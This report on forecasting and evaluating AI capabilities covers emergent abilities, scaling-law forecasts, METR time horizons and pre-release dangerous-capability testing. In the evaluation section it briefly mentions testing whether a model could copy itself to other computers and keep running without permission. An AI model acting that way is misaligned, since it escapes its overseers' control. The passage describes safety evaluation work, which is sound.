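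*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the sudden emergence of abilities as contested. One reason is that some thresholds remain when researchers use a continuous score. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them at regular intervals during training. They plotted each test score against training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

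On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and a set of mathematics word problems in each language), every model scored at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then rose gradually, without a sudden jump. Even so, a forecaster who extended the flat part of the curve would have wrongly predicted no progress.

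Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two multiple-choice exams with a continuous score, the probability of the correct answer, and the bend stayed in the same place. They also used the Brier score, one of the measures under which Schaeffer's team had seen jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With four options, a model that gives each of them 25 per cent scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that puts 70 per cent on a wrong option and 10 per cent on each of the others scores 1.32, and it can bring that down to 0.75 just by spreading its probabilities evenly. Before they reached the threshold, Du's models improved on this score but did no better than a uniform guess. A score can therefore improve smoothly without the model getting better at the task. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes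 this reply as shifting the question from whether a score is continuous to how it should be interpreted against a baseline for the task.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) gives similar evidence from a different kind of measurement, continuous statistics of a model's text such as word length and vocabulary. It reports that several of these jumped at the same time, and argues that a badly chosen score could not explain all the jumps. But the models were small, and the statistics describe a model's text in general, so they are weak evidence about any particular dangerous skill.

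A threshold in the loss would help forecasters if they knew where it was, because they can predict the loss itself quite well and could then estimate how much compute a model would need to cross it. But Du's team located the bend at 2.2 only because some of its models had already passed it, and the flat part of the curve does not show where it ends. The number, like any other loss figure, also does not apply to another developer's models. Du and colleagues add that nobody can guarantee there will be new tipping points at larger scales.

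### The part that luck plays in training

Researchers usually draw these curves from one training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models at each size to see how much the results differed by chance. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. The task was to add numbers longer than any in the training set. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to do this and one that had not, with few in between.

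Variation between random seeds can make a gradual change look sudden. If 30 per cent of runs succeed at one model size and 60 per cent at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size may well see a failure followed by a success, and conclude that the ability needs the larger network. Zhao and colleagues could pick seeds that gave a smooth curve and others that gave a sharp jump. The average over all seeds rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped. Runs still fell into two groups when the team replaced exact matches with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. This is evidence that a better measure does not always remove the jump.

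The minimum size needed for success was also smaller than a single series of runs would suggest. A few models succeeded with only three layers, or with only two attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) per layer, well below the size at which most runs did. Training many small models might therefore reveal early examples of an ability that a single run would miss.

Zhao's team lacked the resources to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took two small ones from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, replaced part of each network with random values and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the text, the runs of the model with 0.5 billion parameters split into a successful group and one that scored near zero, while the model with 1.5 billion always scored at about chance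 level or better. The low group fell below the 25 per cent that guessing gives because those models had not learned to answer in the required format. The sudden improvement in this experiment therefore came largely from learning to give a valid answer, and much less from gaining the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test.

These results would be useful to an insurer, since a developer who could train a model 200 times could report, for example, that it acquired some dangerous skill in 60 per cent of the runs. Developers of frontier models normally have only one large run. They can test the finished model, but they have no set of similar runs from which to estimate beforehand the probability that the model will acquire such a skill.

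### Gradual progress overall and the score that matters

Google DeepMind bases part of its safety planning on the assumption that progress will be roughly continuous. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general abilities will not make large jumps as long as compute, research effort and other inputs increase fairly gradually. If they are right, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, without yet having to protect against arbitrarily capable systems.

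The assumption concerns only general ability, so a particular skill could still appear abruptly, as GPT-3's addition did. It also doesn't limit how fast ability grows in calendar time. Shah and colleagues think AI systems may come to automate much of the research that improves them, so a curve that is smooth in compute could still rise too fast for a regulator to respond. Developers also train large models at widely spaced sizes. There was no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so even a smooth curve would have reached the public as a jump from 8 to 80 per cent accuracy at addition.

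A smooth score also has to relate to something people care about. Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. The company's security staff want to know the probability that an intruder completes all ten, so the relevant score is p^L, and the share of steps completed is useful mainly for predicting it. Because the sharp score measures the risk the staff care about, it is not merely an artefact of bad testing.

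*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at fixed intervals and wants each piece to be right, so her benefit levels off as the success rate approaches 100 per cent. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks at a tolerable rate of error, and she may keep benefiting from larger models without limit. They use the same ability but need different scores to measure its value to them. Fogelson's team argues that policymakers must decide which score is appropriate before drawing conclusions from a trend.

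If a forecaster knows p and L, she can calculate p^L, so a sharp curve can still be predictable. But small errors in p compound over many steps. If she forecasts that a model will get each step right with probability 0.90, give or take 0.03, her forecast for a ten-step task runs from 25 to 48 per cent. For a fifty-step task it runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 per cent, a factor of 28. An error of three percentage points would be respectable in most forecasts of a model's accuracy, but over fifty steps it can separate a remote danger from one that an attacker could exploit with a few dozen attempts.

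The independence assumption matters more for such tasks than for arithmetic. A model that works with software tools can often see that a step has failed and try again. If it gets each step right with probability 0.8 and can retry each failed step once, its chance of success per step rises to 0.96, and its chance of completing all ten steps rises from 11 to 66 per cent. But if one step needs a skill the model lacks, improving on the other nine will not help. Turning a smooth curve into a probability of success therefore requires knowing the structure of the task.

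### A forecast of emergence in small models

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when an ability would appear during training, and recorded the predictions and pass marks before producing the data. The ability was induction, which means continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears on one page and "Ada" on the next, a model with this ability predicts "Lovelace". Earlier research had shown that before induction appears, the network forms a simpler part that uses information from the preceding token. Howe used the formation of this part as a sign that induction would follow.

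In 30 small networks that differed only in their random seed, induction appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The warning sign appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, and its timing predicted almost exactly the order in which the runs developed induction. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order just as well but only 50 steps ahead, so in practice it detected the change as it happened. Howe then fixed a 300-step forecast window and tested it on new runs. Induction appeared within the window in all ten runs of a wider network, and in nine out of ten runs when Howe replaced the artificial training language.

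The experiment also included networks that could not learn induction, because Howe had removed the repeated patterns from their training data or given them too few layers. Few studies of early warning signs include such cases, which are needed to measure false alarms. The warning sign gave no false alarms in the original language. Howe then designed a language in which looking back at the preceding token was useful even without induction, and the sign appeared in all ten networks that could not learn induction. Requiring a second sign, an early improvement in the model's behaviour, removed these false alarms.

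The fixed window also failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which more than doubled the gap between the warning sign and the ability. A proportional rule worked better, with the ability arriving at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning sign had appeared. This rule passed a further test on five new runs. Under this rule, if an ability were to appear on day 60 of a training run, the warning sign would appear on about day 50.

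Howe says the work has not established that the method can be used on frontier models. Researchers know a precursor for induction, but not for most worrying abilities. Frontier developers also have single runs, with no comparable models in which they have blocked the ability, and they often change their training methods. The results also call for caution because they come from one author's work on one ability in very small networks, and Howe recorded the predictions in the project's own public repository, not an outside registry. The method predicts when an ability will appear during a run, not how large a model has to be to develop it, so a developer could use it to decide whether to stop a run but not whether to start one.

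### Could anyone have made the forecast beforehand?

A risk calculation depends less on whether an ability appears suddenly than on whether someone could have extrapolated the relevant score before training the larger model. For three-digit addition, a tester probably could have made a useful estimate, because the task was easy to specify and she could have generated as many questions as she needed and counted the correct digits. But Schaeffer's team chose its smoother score three years after OpenAI published GPT-3's results, when researchers already knew which ability to look for and how the curve ended. A good fit found afterwards is weaker evidence of predictability than a forecast made beforehand with a stated margin of error.

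GPT-3's developers knew about the Word in Context test and had results from several sizes of model, but their best explanation was still misleading. Performance on the two multiple-choice exams that showed a threshold in Du's experiment would also have been hard to forecast, because even the probability of the correct answer stayed flat until the models reached that threshold. In such cases a forecaster can name the possible outcome but has no good basis for giving it a probability, which is uncertainty in the narrow sense.

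Dangerous abilities are often harder to score than exam answers. Testers can divide a known type of cyberattack into steps and count how many a model completes, which gives them a smoother score to extrapolate. Partial progress towards inventing a new kind of attack is harder to define, because nobody has a list of the steps. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) warns that difficult tasks in general may not have smooth measures.

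Ganguli and colleagues also observed that whole areas of competence can go unnoticed until someone happens to give the model the right input. Changing the scoring method won't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. Developers can prepare for some surprises by running a wide range of tests on every model size and keeping the full answers to rescore later. For abilities they have already identified, they can also publish a forecast of the score that matters before the large training run begins.

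## Can a model's skill at particular tasks be forecast before it is trained?

Before a large training run, developers usually forecast a test score in two steps. They predict the new model's loss from its planned size and amount of training data, and then use smaller models to estimate the score that corresponds to that loss. The best forecasts come within two percentage points of the result, but in other cases scores follow no curve that researchers know how to extend.

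### A ladder of small models

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried the two-step method on two language models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens of text, the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. They based the forecast on a "ladder" of 16 smaller models with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Training the ladder took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for the two large models.

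They mainly used a task loss instead of the average loss over all kinds of text. The task loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers to one particular test. For example, a question in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, describes a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away, and offers four possible next sentences. The task loss on this question depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct one.

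In the first step, the team fitted a formula of the Chinchilla type to the ladder models' task losses, with separate coefficients for each test. In the second, they fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy, which one can write as

accuracy = floor + rise / (1 + e^(s(L − M)))

L is the task loss, M is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between its floor and its ceiling, and s sets how steep the curve is. A weak model with a high loss scores near the floor, roughly what guessing would give, and accuracy rises to nearly 100 per cent as the loss approaches zero.

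The curve also determines how much an error in the first step changes the predicted accuracy. With illustrative values of 0.25 for the floor, 0.75 for the rise, 0.8 for M and 8 for s, a true loss of 0.8 gives an accuracy of 62.5 per cent, but a forecaster who overestimates the loss by 5 per cent will predict about 57 per cent. At a true loss of 0.4, where the curve is nearly flat, the same relative error changes the predicted accuracy by only half a percentage point.

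On MMLU, HellaSwag and two other tests, the forecasts for both large models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. The average error across all eight tests was about 4 points. The worst forecasts were for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the team underestimated both models' scores by about 17 per cent of their value.

Bhagia and colleagues also found a way to tell in advance which forecasts are likely to be poor. They measured how much the loss on each of ten tests varied across the last ten versions of their largest ladder model saved during training. Accuracy forecasts tended to be worse on tests where the loss varied more (a correlation of 0.82). They had left two of the ten tests out of their main results because the measurements were so noisy. A risk analyst could use this variation to decide which forecasts need a wider margin of error.

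The method worked only because the team chose a suitable test format. They computed each model's loss on every candidate answer and counted the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In the more usual format, the model sees all the options and replies with a letter, which models with fewer than several billion parameters cannot do reliably. The ladder models were too small to give a useful trend in that format, even on the same questions.

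### GPT-4's programming score

Alongside its forecast of GPT-4's loss, OpenAI predicted how well the model would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a computer can check. It went straight from compute to ability. OpenAI had smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, attempt each problem, and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of their pass rates:

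−mean(ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

C is the compute, and α and k are fitted constants. Taking logarithms gives the harder problems more influence. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90 per cent of its attempts and another in 1 per cent. If the second figure rises to 10 per cent, the ordinary average rises from about 46 to 50 per cent, while the geometric mean, which corresponds to the average logarithm, rises from about 9 to 30 per cent.

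OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training, using only information from before the run. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 scored lower than predicted. OpenAI did not quantify any of these errors.

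This was a real forecast across a factor of 1,000 in compute, and it predicted something much closer to a useful skill than the loss is. But it left out the problems that small models could hardly ever solve, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. Those problems may well matter most for a safety forecast, since a larger model that solved them would be doing something its predecessors could not.

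Testers can measure some very low pass rates by letting the model try thousands of times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), which builds on this idea, compares two HumanEval problems. As models grew from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate rose from 36 to 80 per cent on the easier problem and from about 0.06 to 0.8 per cent on the harder one. The second increase is thirteenfold but adds almost nothing to an average of the two. The three smallest models in the comparison had pass rates of zero on the harder problem.

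### Going directly from compute to a score

A forecaster who uses two steps may make an error in each. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, therefore skipped the loss altogether. Working at Apple, they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

−ln Q = A/C^α

to the scores on twelve tests. Q is the accuracy and C is the compute, while A and α differ from test to test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counted as 0 and a perfect score as 1. With an illustrative α of 0.2, a model with an accuracy of 50 per cent would reach about 65 per cent with ten times the compute.

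The formula, fitted to smaller training runs, predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The error was larger on some tests, including 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a comparison of methods, the direct forecast was off by 1.5 points on average and two versions of the two-step method by between 4 and 5, although the two-step curves often fitted the smaller runs better.

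Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error exceeded 30 points. But the two studies used different formulas, and the Apple team compared models with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, while the ratio varied widely among the ladder models. The ladder forecasts also extrapolated much further. The larger target model used about 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, compared with 6.7 times in the Apple study. Neither result therefore settles which method would work better for a frontier model.

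Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to cover repeated attempts at programming problems, with an average error of about 3 points. But they gave only average errors, without the calibrated margins for individual forecasts that a safety analyst needs. They also fitted the main formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points better than guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. Their method can therefore predict how fast an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when it will appear.

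The result also depended on the training data. When the team trained models on web pages instead of a mixture that included mathematics and programming, general test scores still followed the curve, but mathematics and programming scores stayed near zero or near chance. A forecaster who knew the compute but not the data would have badly overestimated those skills.

These forecasts are also for models straight out of pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can greatly change a model's test scores without changing its pre-training compute. It therefore focuses on forecasting the limit of what models can attain rather than their average performance. The limit is often more relevant to safety, because a regulator wants to know what someone using good methods could get out of a given amount of compute, and an average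 includes developers who used poor ones.

### Predicting one ability from others

Most researchers cannot afford to train dozens of models, but they can test published ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Scores on different tests were so closely correlated that a single combined measure accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and three such measures together accounted for about 97 per cent.

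Ruan and colleagues then assumed that a model's performance on a more complicated task depends on these three measures. Developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general ability, so two models with the same compute may score very differently. But models with the same three measures should perform similarly whoever built them, so a researcher can fit one S-shaped curve to all the model families together.

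They fitted such curves to weaker models and checked them against stronger ones. Four of the tasks, including three-digit subtraction and answering questions in Persian, came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. The curves often predicted where scores would start to rise, even though some of the models used for fitting did only slightly better than guessing. They also predicted GPT-4's scores as a software agent from those of weaker models. In May 2024 they published their fitted curves, and four months later they compared them with the results of 20 newly released models, including Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time. The results stayed close to the curves.

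Ruan's team published these last predictions in advance, but the method requires the new model's scores on the simpler tests. GPT-4's scores were already available when the team predicted its performance as an agent. For a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict those scores from compute. The method is therefore better suited to replacing an expensive test with several cheap ones than to deciding whether to start a training run.

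*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it can forecast a model's accuracy only after training has begun. Its forecasts come from a neural network that uses the model's accuracy so far and losses on individual tokens. The network predicts how accuracy will develop on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve. It also works on families of models that were not in its training data.

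### Tests on which the curves fail

The successful forecasts mostly concern tests that the researchers had chosen as suitable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at all 46 tests from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 (39 per cent) showed the smooth relation between loss and score that a simple scaling law assumes. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

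Small decisions could also change the result. To compare models trained on different texts, researchers have to measure the models' losses on the same text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. RedPajama seemed to be the better training text when they measured the losses on web pages, but C4 seemed better when they measured them on computer code.

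They then compared tests that appeared in both Gadre's study and a later one. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores followed a clean scaling law in the later study but rose and fell in Gadre's, where the questions had fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the later study found no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Tests outside the 39 per cent may still be predictable by other methods. Lourie and colleagues counted a test as predictable only if its scores came close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They put S-shaped improvements in a separate category because these are difficult to extrapolate, but Bhagia's and Ruan's teams successfully forecast some S-shaped curves. The data also came from only two research projects, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may overcome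 some of the problems. Still, the 39 per cent figure is a good reason to check that a standard scaling law works for a new test before trusting it.

Some trends have even reversed. In 2022 and 2023, a competition called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models did worse. In one of them, hindsight neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the outcome. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, because every good bet in them wins and every bad one loses. The model then has to judge a bet whose outcome didn't match the odds, for instance a bad bet that won. Larger models became worse at this until GPT-4, which did well, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted that it would do badly.

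### Why the wrong answers matter

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though the task loss falls smoothly and the possible answers are fixed. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Whether a model gets a question right depends on the probability it gives to each wrong answer as well as to the correct one.

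Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer on a four-option question. If it divides the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer, it gets the question wrong. The task loss is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the 0.4.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models on twelve tests. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions when the score was the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. That share fell to about 40 per cent when they rescaled the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1, which makes the score depend on the wrong answers too. It fell further when they scored each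 answer as right or wrong. The Brier score, a smoother measure, did not solve the problem because it also depends on the wrong answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations need not cancel out over a large number of questions, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another matters only if one of them is a serious rival to the correct answer. To predict accuracy properly, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong answer to every question. The researchers saw some hope for this, since the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tended to rise together as compute increased. However, for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

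Bhagia's and Krajewski's teams predicted scores on several multiple-choice tests with small errors, which shows that the total score can still be fairly predictable. A forecaster may know that a model will answer 70 per cent of a large exam correctly without knowing which questions it will get right. That is enough to compare two models, but not to tell whether a model will get a particular dangerous step right. In real use, a model usually has no list of options to choose from, so a forecaster also has to allow for mistakes that a multiple-choice test would not list.

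### Trends across many models

Outsiders seldom know how much compute a developer has used, but they know when a model came out, so they can plot test results against release dates and extend the trend. The best-known example comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on long tasks, mainly in software engineering. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself may finish a one-hour task in a few minutes.

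In March 2025, METR found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) updated the tasks and estimates in January 2026, the doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, but it was 89 days for models released since 2024.

The choice between these rates makes a large difference within a single year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. With a doubling time of 207 days, which is close to METR's original estimate, the forecast for the newer model would have been

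60 minutes × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes, or about 3.2 hours.

With a doubling time of 89 days, it would have been

60 minutes × 2^(346/89) ≈ 888 minutes, or about 15 hours.

The measured figure was about 12 hours, nearly four times the slower forecast.

Nobody could have made the faster forecast with confidence in February 2025, even though it looks good now. METR calculated the 89-day figure in January 2026, when it had already seen most of the period the figure was meant to predict. Its original report had mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, but based this on very few models. A fairer test starts from the latest model METR had measured by January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and had a time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. For Opus 4.6, released 73 days later, the 89-day rate gives 9.4 hours and the 196-day rate gives 6.9 hours, both of which would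 have been too low.

The measurements themselves have large uncertainties. A revision to METR's method in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, enough to turn 15 hours into 12. In the January update, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. Rapid improvement in models makes forecasts harder to check. By May 2026, METR considered any value above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, and its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June was unstable.

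The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, has been steadier. According to Epoch AI's article *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, based on data up to December 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best score in September 2026 should have been about 166. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score that month, 167.

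A forecaster working before the acceleration would have done much worse. Epoch AI estimates that the index was then rising about half as fast, at roughly 8 points a year. Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 gives about 153 for September 2026. The trend was a good guide while the rate of progress stayed the same, but it could not be used to foresee the change. Even with a perfect forecast of the index, a regulator would not know what the next model can do, because one index point does not correspond to any particular task.

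People who combine such trends with their own judgement have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong records in forecasting contests. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An analyst can widen the margin of error in both directions if forecasts are too high as often as too low, but a developer who relies on forecasts that are mostly too low will tend to prepare its safeguards too late.

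### Averages, named tasks and tasks without a test

An average over many tests is the easiest of these scores to forecast, but like the average loss, it can hide a large change in one task. If a model's score on one of 50 tests rises from 10 to 90 per cent and the others stay the same, the average rises by 1.6 points, which is within the typical error of even the better forecasts described above.

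Developers can sometimes forecast, with a margin of error, how well a model will perform a task that already has a test. They need smaller models that show some ability at the task, the same kind of training data for the larger model, and evidence that earlier forecasts for similar tests were accurate. Developers often lack the first of these for dangerous tasks, because small models score at or near zero. They can still keep testing as their models grow and make a forecast once scores start to rise, but the warning will then cover only the next model or two.

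A task that nobody has thought to test has no scores to extrapolate. Ruan and colleagues' results offer some help, because if most abilities rise together, a model that is much better on known tests will probably be better at unknown tasks too. But they found this pattern in standard tests of language, mathematics and programming. An ability that depends on a few rare documents in the training data, such as knowing the practical details of growing a particular pathogen, may not follow it. Even if it did, a developer who knew only that the next model would be more capable would not know to look for that ability.

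## How much of what a model can do shows up in tests before release?

Once a developer has trained a model, testers can give it tasks and see what it does instead of forecasting its abilities from smaller models. If the model breaks into a simulated computer network, they know it can. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given it the wrong tools or stopped it too soon.

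### The steps of an evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation begins with a particular harm. For example, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, to find out whether it could automate AI research or copy itself to other computers and keep running there without permission.

Testers cannot let a model escape to find out whether it can, so they need tasks that stand in for the harm. METR relied mainly on the timed software tasks from which it calculates time horizons. This assumes that a model that cannot finish a day's programming unaided is unlikely to be able to run a research programme. For some dangers, even the stand-in is a problem, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, testing whether a model can help develop weapons might require asking it to do some of that work. The tasks should also vary in difficulty, so that testers can see a model improving before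 it can complete the hardest ones. An example protocol from METR (2024) ranges from tasks that current models can complete to tasks that might indicate a worrying level of ability.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, mentions carefully crafted prompts and access to external tools. Testers usually also write a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results so the model can continue. If they can, they use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

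The testers then score the attempts, and for programming tasks another program can often check whether the result works. A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task several times and combine the results. METR put the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

Finally, someone compares the score with a capability threshold or with earlier models, and the developer decides what safeguards to apply. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement with respect to the two harms it considered. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has a guide for outside evaluators that describes much the same sequence, from setting objectives to writing up the results.

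### What a failed attempt leaves open

A test score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do, because the model may have latent capabilities, which are abilities it did not show in testing. The testers, or anyone else with access to the model, may later find a prompt that draws out a better performance.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much untapped ability a finished model can have. It reviews techniques that people apply to a model after its main training, and converts each improvement into the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. A technique has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5 if it improves a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would.

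One example was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers had taught to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On tests of facts and mathematics, it beat the full-sized GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, so learning to use tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. On many tests, encouraging a model to think step by step helped more than a ninefold increase would have. This required no further training, although each answer took about ten times as much compute to produce.

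Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and the further training they needed typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. The review cites an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, so 1 per cent would be $500,000. Many more organisations can afford that than can afford to train a frontier model.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were narrow. A calculator, for example, helps a model with sums but not with chemistry. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so the individual figures are mainly of historical interest. But people may use a model for years after its tests, with techniques that had not been invented when it was tested.

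Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer: applying safeguards before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks a model would be dangerous if it succeeded at 60 per cent of a set of cyberattacks, and expects later techniques to raise its score by as much as 20 percentage points. The developer should apply the safeguards when the model scores 40 per cent. The 20-point estimate is hard to justify, because past techniques are only a rough guide to future ones.

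### How long the model may work

Testers also have to decide how much compute a model may use on each attempt, usually by setting a budget in tokens, which covers everything the model reads and writes. Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely made much difference in tests of hacking, because most models soon got stuck. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, this changed with models released around November 2025, which could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. On about 8 per cent of the tasks, models succeeded only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

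Attempts with the larger budget cost AISI about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. A tester who stops at 10 million tokens to save money may therefore miss attacks that an ordinary criminal could afford.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of the token budget on a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had estimated with the smaller budget that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate the same increase would take about 13 months. The trend for recent models was also about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget.

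The 14-hour figure calls for some caution because the longest task in AISI's hacking suite is 12 hours, according to AISI. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the suite's longest tasks almost every time, even with the small budget. When a model passes nearly every task, its score shows that it has reached the level the suite tests, but not how far above that level it is.

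*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested whether the pattern holds outside hacking. The researchers, working mainly at AISI, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much more compute than usual on five tests, with ten attempts at each task. The models could submit a new answer after a wrong one and could replace earlier parts of a long attempt with a summary. The average gains over the usual budgets were as follows.

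| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
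| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. But on HealthBench, the models hardly improved even with over 600 times as many tokens. Testers therefore cannot correct an old score by adding a standard amount for missing compute. The gains on the first two tests also varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

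On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving when they reached the limit, as were all ten models on a separate set of hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also chose simple, general techniques, so a scaffold tailored to one kind of task might get even better results.

How much extra compute helps a model depends largely on whether the model can find out that it is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each one was correct, but only 9 when they did not. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets this feedback automatically, because the break-in either works or fails. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may have to wait days for a result and may not understand what went wrong. Extra compute may therefore reveal more hidden ability in hacking than in biology.

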